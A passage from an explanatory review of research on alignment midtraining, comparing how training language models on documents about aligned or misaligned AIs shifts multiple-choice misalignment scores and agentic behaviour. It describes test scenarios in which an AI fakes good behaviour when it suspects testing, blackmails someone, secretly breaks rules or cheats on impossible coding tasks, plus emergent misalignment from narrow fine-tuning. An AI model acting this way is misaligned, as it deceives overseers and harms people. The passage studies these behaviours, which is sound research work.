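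For a base model, there may be little difference between learning this and learning how an AI behaves. Its choice of letter is a prediction about a character, as in the sycophancy tests. Tice and colleagues define the "alignment prior" as the range of behaviors a base model draws on when it plays a particular character, and the letters are reasonable evidence of that. But they also describe the models as fulfilling learned expectations. A choice between two printed actions also doesn't show what a model would do if it had to generate the action itself. Swapping the styles of the two options, or asking the same questions about a human employee, would at least show how specific the learned preference is.

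Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of fiction about virtuous AIs and other beings, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. Both had much weaker effects than the main alignment documents. They acknowledge that the main reason may be that the alignment documents were more similar to the test questions. A reader of an early draft had guessed the same. One of the researchers replied that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the character should behave, because so much of the text went to plot and scenery. Both explanations fit the results, since the stories differed from the alignment documents both in similarity to the test questions and in how much of the text described behavior directly.

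Another reader objected that the method might hide the early signs of misalignment better than it prevents misalignment. The questions can't settle this, because choosing some of the misaligned options would mean admitting to misalignment. In one scenario, an AI suspects it is being tested, and the misaligned option is to behave well for now while planning to act differently later. An AI with such a plan would have good reason to choose the other option.

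To validate the questions, Tice and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This shows that a capable model can tell which option is misaligned and can produce either score when instructed to. A few of the labels are debatable. For example, obeying an instruction to keep the system prompt secret is labelled as misaligned.

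A second validation tested the score on models whose written answers were known to be bad. The researchers fine-tuned the post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Such narrow training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned models showed this effect and also chose the misaligned letter much more often, so the score responds to a change that is visible in free-form text. The alignment documents did not consistently protect against the effect. The alignment model also developed emergent misalignment, and none of the four training mixes consistently produced better written answers than the others.

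### After post-training

Tice and colleagues post-trained all the models in the same way, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. They tested the post-trained models with several system prompts, including "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". The table gives the rates for the questions with matching documents.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, helpful, honest and harmless prompt |
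|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misalignment documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misalignment documents after midtraining only | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Alignment documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Alignment documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
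| Alignment documents after midtraining only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the alignment model 9%. On the held-out questions, the rates were 31% and 7%. The effect of the alignment documents therefore lasted through a fairly long period of further training.

The base model's rate, however, predicted the finer differences poorly. Among the models trained on alignment documents, the one with the lowest base rate (0.9%) did worse than the one with the highest (9.2%) when there was no system prompt. A reader had predicted that adding the documents at the end of ordinary training would work about as well as adding them earlier, and the results in the last row of the table largely support this.

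The main misalignment model ended up at 21%, well below the unfiltered model's 34%. It should have stayed above the unfiltered model if reading about misbehaving AIs simply made a model misbehave. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in post-training. The models that saw misalignment documents late stayed above 42%, so the effect didn't extend to them.

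The unfiltered model is also a weak baseline. With the same prompt and without the alignment documents, the post-trained Llama 2 7B chose the misaligned action 19% of the time, OLMo 3 7B 13% and OLMo 2 7B 8%. The 34% may partly reflect the safety data in the study's post-training, which focused on harmful requests from users rather than on deception or power-seeking by the AI, so it is unclear how much the documents would add to better post-training.

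Tice and colleagues then trained the models on another 1.9 million conversations, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates stayed close to their levels at the end of post-training. The researchers had reported in an early draft that less of this training returned some models to their base rates, but they withdrew this finding after the larger run.

### Written answers and actions

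*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses the same kind of scenario as an open-ended test. The model gets the question without the two options and writes a reply, and another language model judges whether the reply is closer to the aligned or the misaligned action. The option letters and the clues in the options' wording can no longer affect the reply, but the result depends on the judge.

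OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports the broadest test of whether the letters predict behavior. OpenAI's researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents, another on 230,000 of the misalignment documents, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, with no safety training. In every test, the models reasoned before answering or acting.

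On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with the alignment version best and the misalignment version worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the held-out questions. The alignment and misalignment versions scored about the same on five of the seven tests based on written replies. The alignment version did better on a scenario that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone, and the misalignment version on a test of concern for human well-being. On all seven tests, both versions did at least as well as the model with no added documents.

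The remaining tests gave the models tasks in which they could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming problems. The alignment version did best on some of these tests and worst on another, and the three averages did not differ significantly. For this model, the letters reflected a real effect of the documents, but that effect did not consistently extend to actions.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by making alignment failures more salient to the model, whichever action the AI in the story takes. This could also help explain why Tice and colleagues' misalignment model finished below the unfiltered one. One of the original researchers largely accepted this reading of OpenAI's results, but pointed to gains on a few action tests. The researcher said the team had made the documents in about three days to answer a narrow question, and expected better ones to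 affect actions more. The OpenAI experiment also used only about 340 million tokens of documents, all added after pretraining.

Training on other kinds of document may transfer better to a model's actions. Before the usual alignment training, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents that discuss a written specification of how the model should behave. They report that this substantially reduced misaligned behavior when the models acted as agents.

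Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, evaluated the same models using both log-probabilities and written replies. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. After post-training, they read the log-probabilities of the two options in moral dilemmas, because a model asked to write an answer might refuse to choose. They also tried to trick the models into fulfilling harmful requests and judged the replies.

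The two tests favored different training schedules. Models that saw the reflections from the start of pretraining chose the risky option in the dilemmas less often, while a model that saw them only in midtraining showed no improvement. But the midtraining model was more robust against the harmful requests than the one that had seen the reflections only during pretraining. The tests differ in subject as well as method, so the disagreement can't be attributed to log-probabilities alone. Still, a developer who had looked only at the dilemmas would have concluded that adding the reflections in midtraining did not help.
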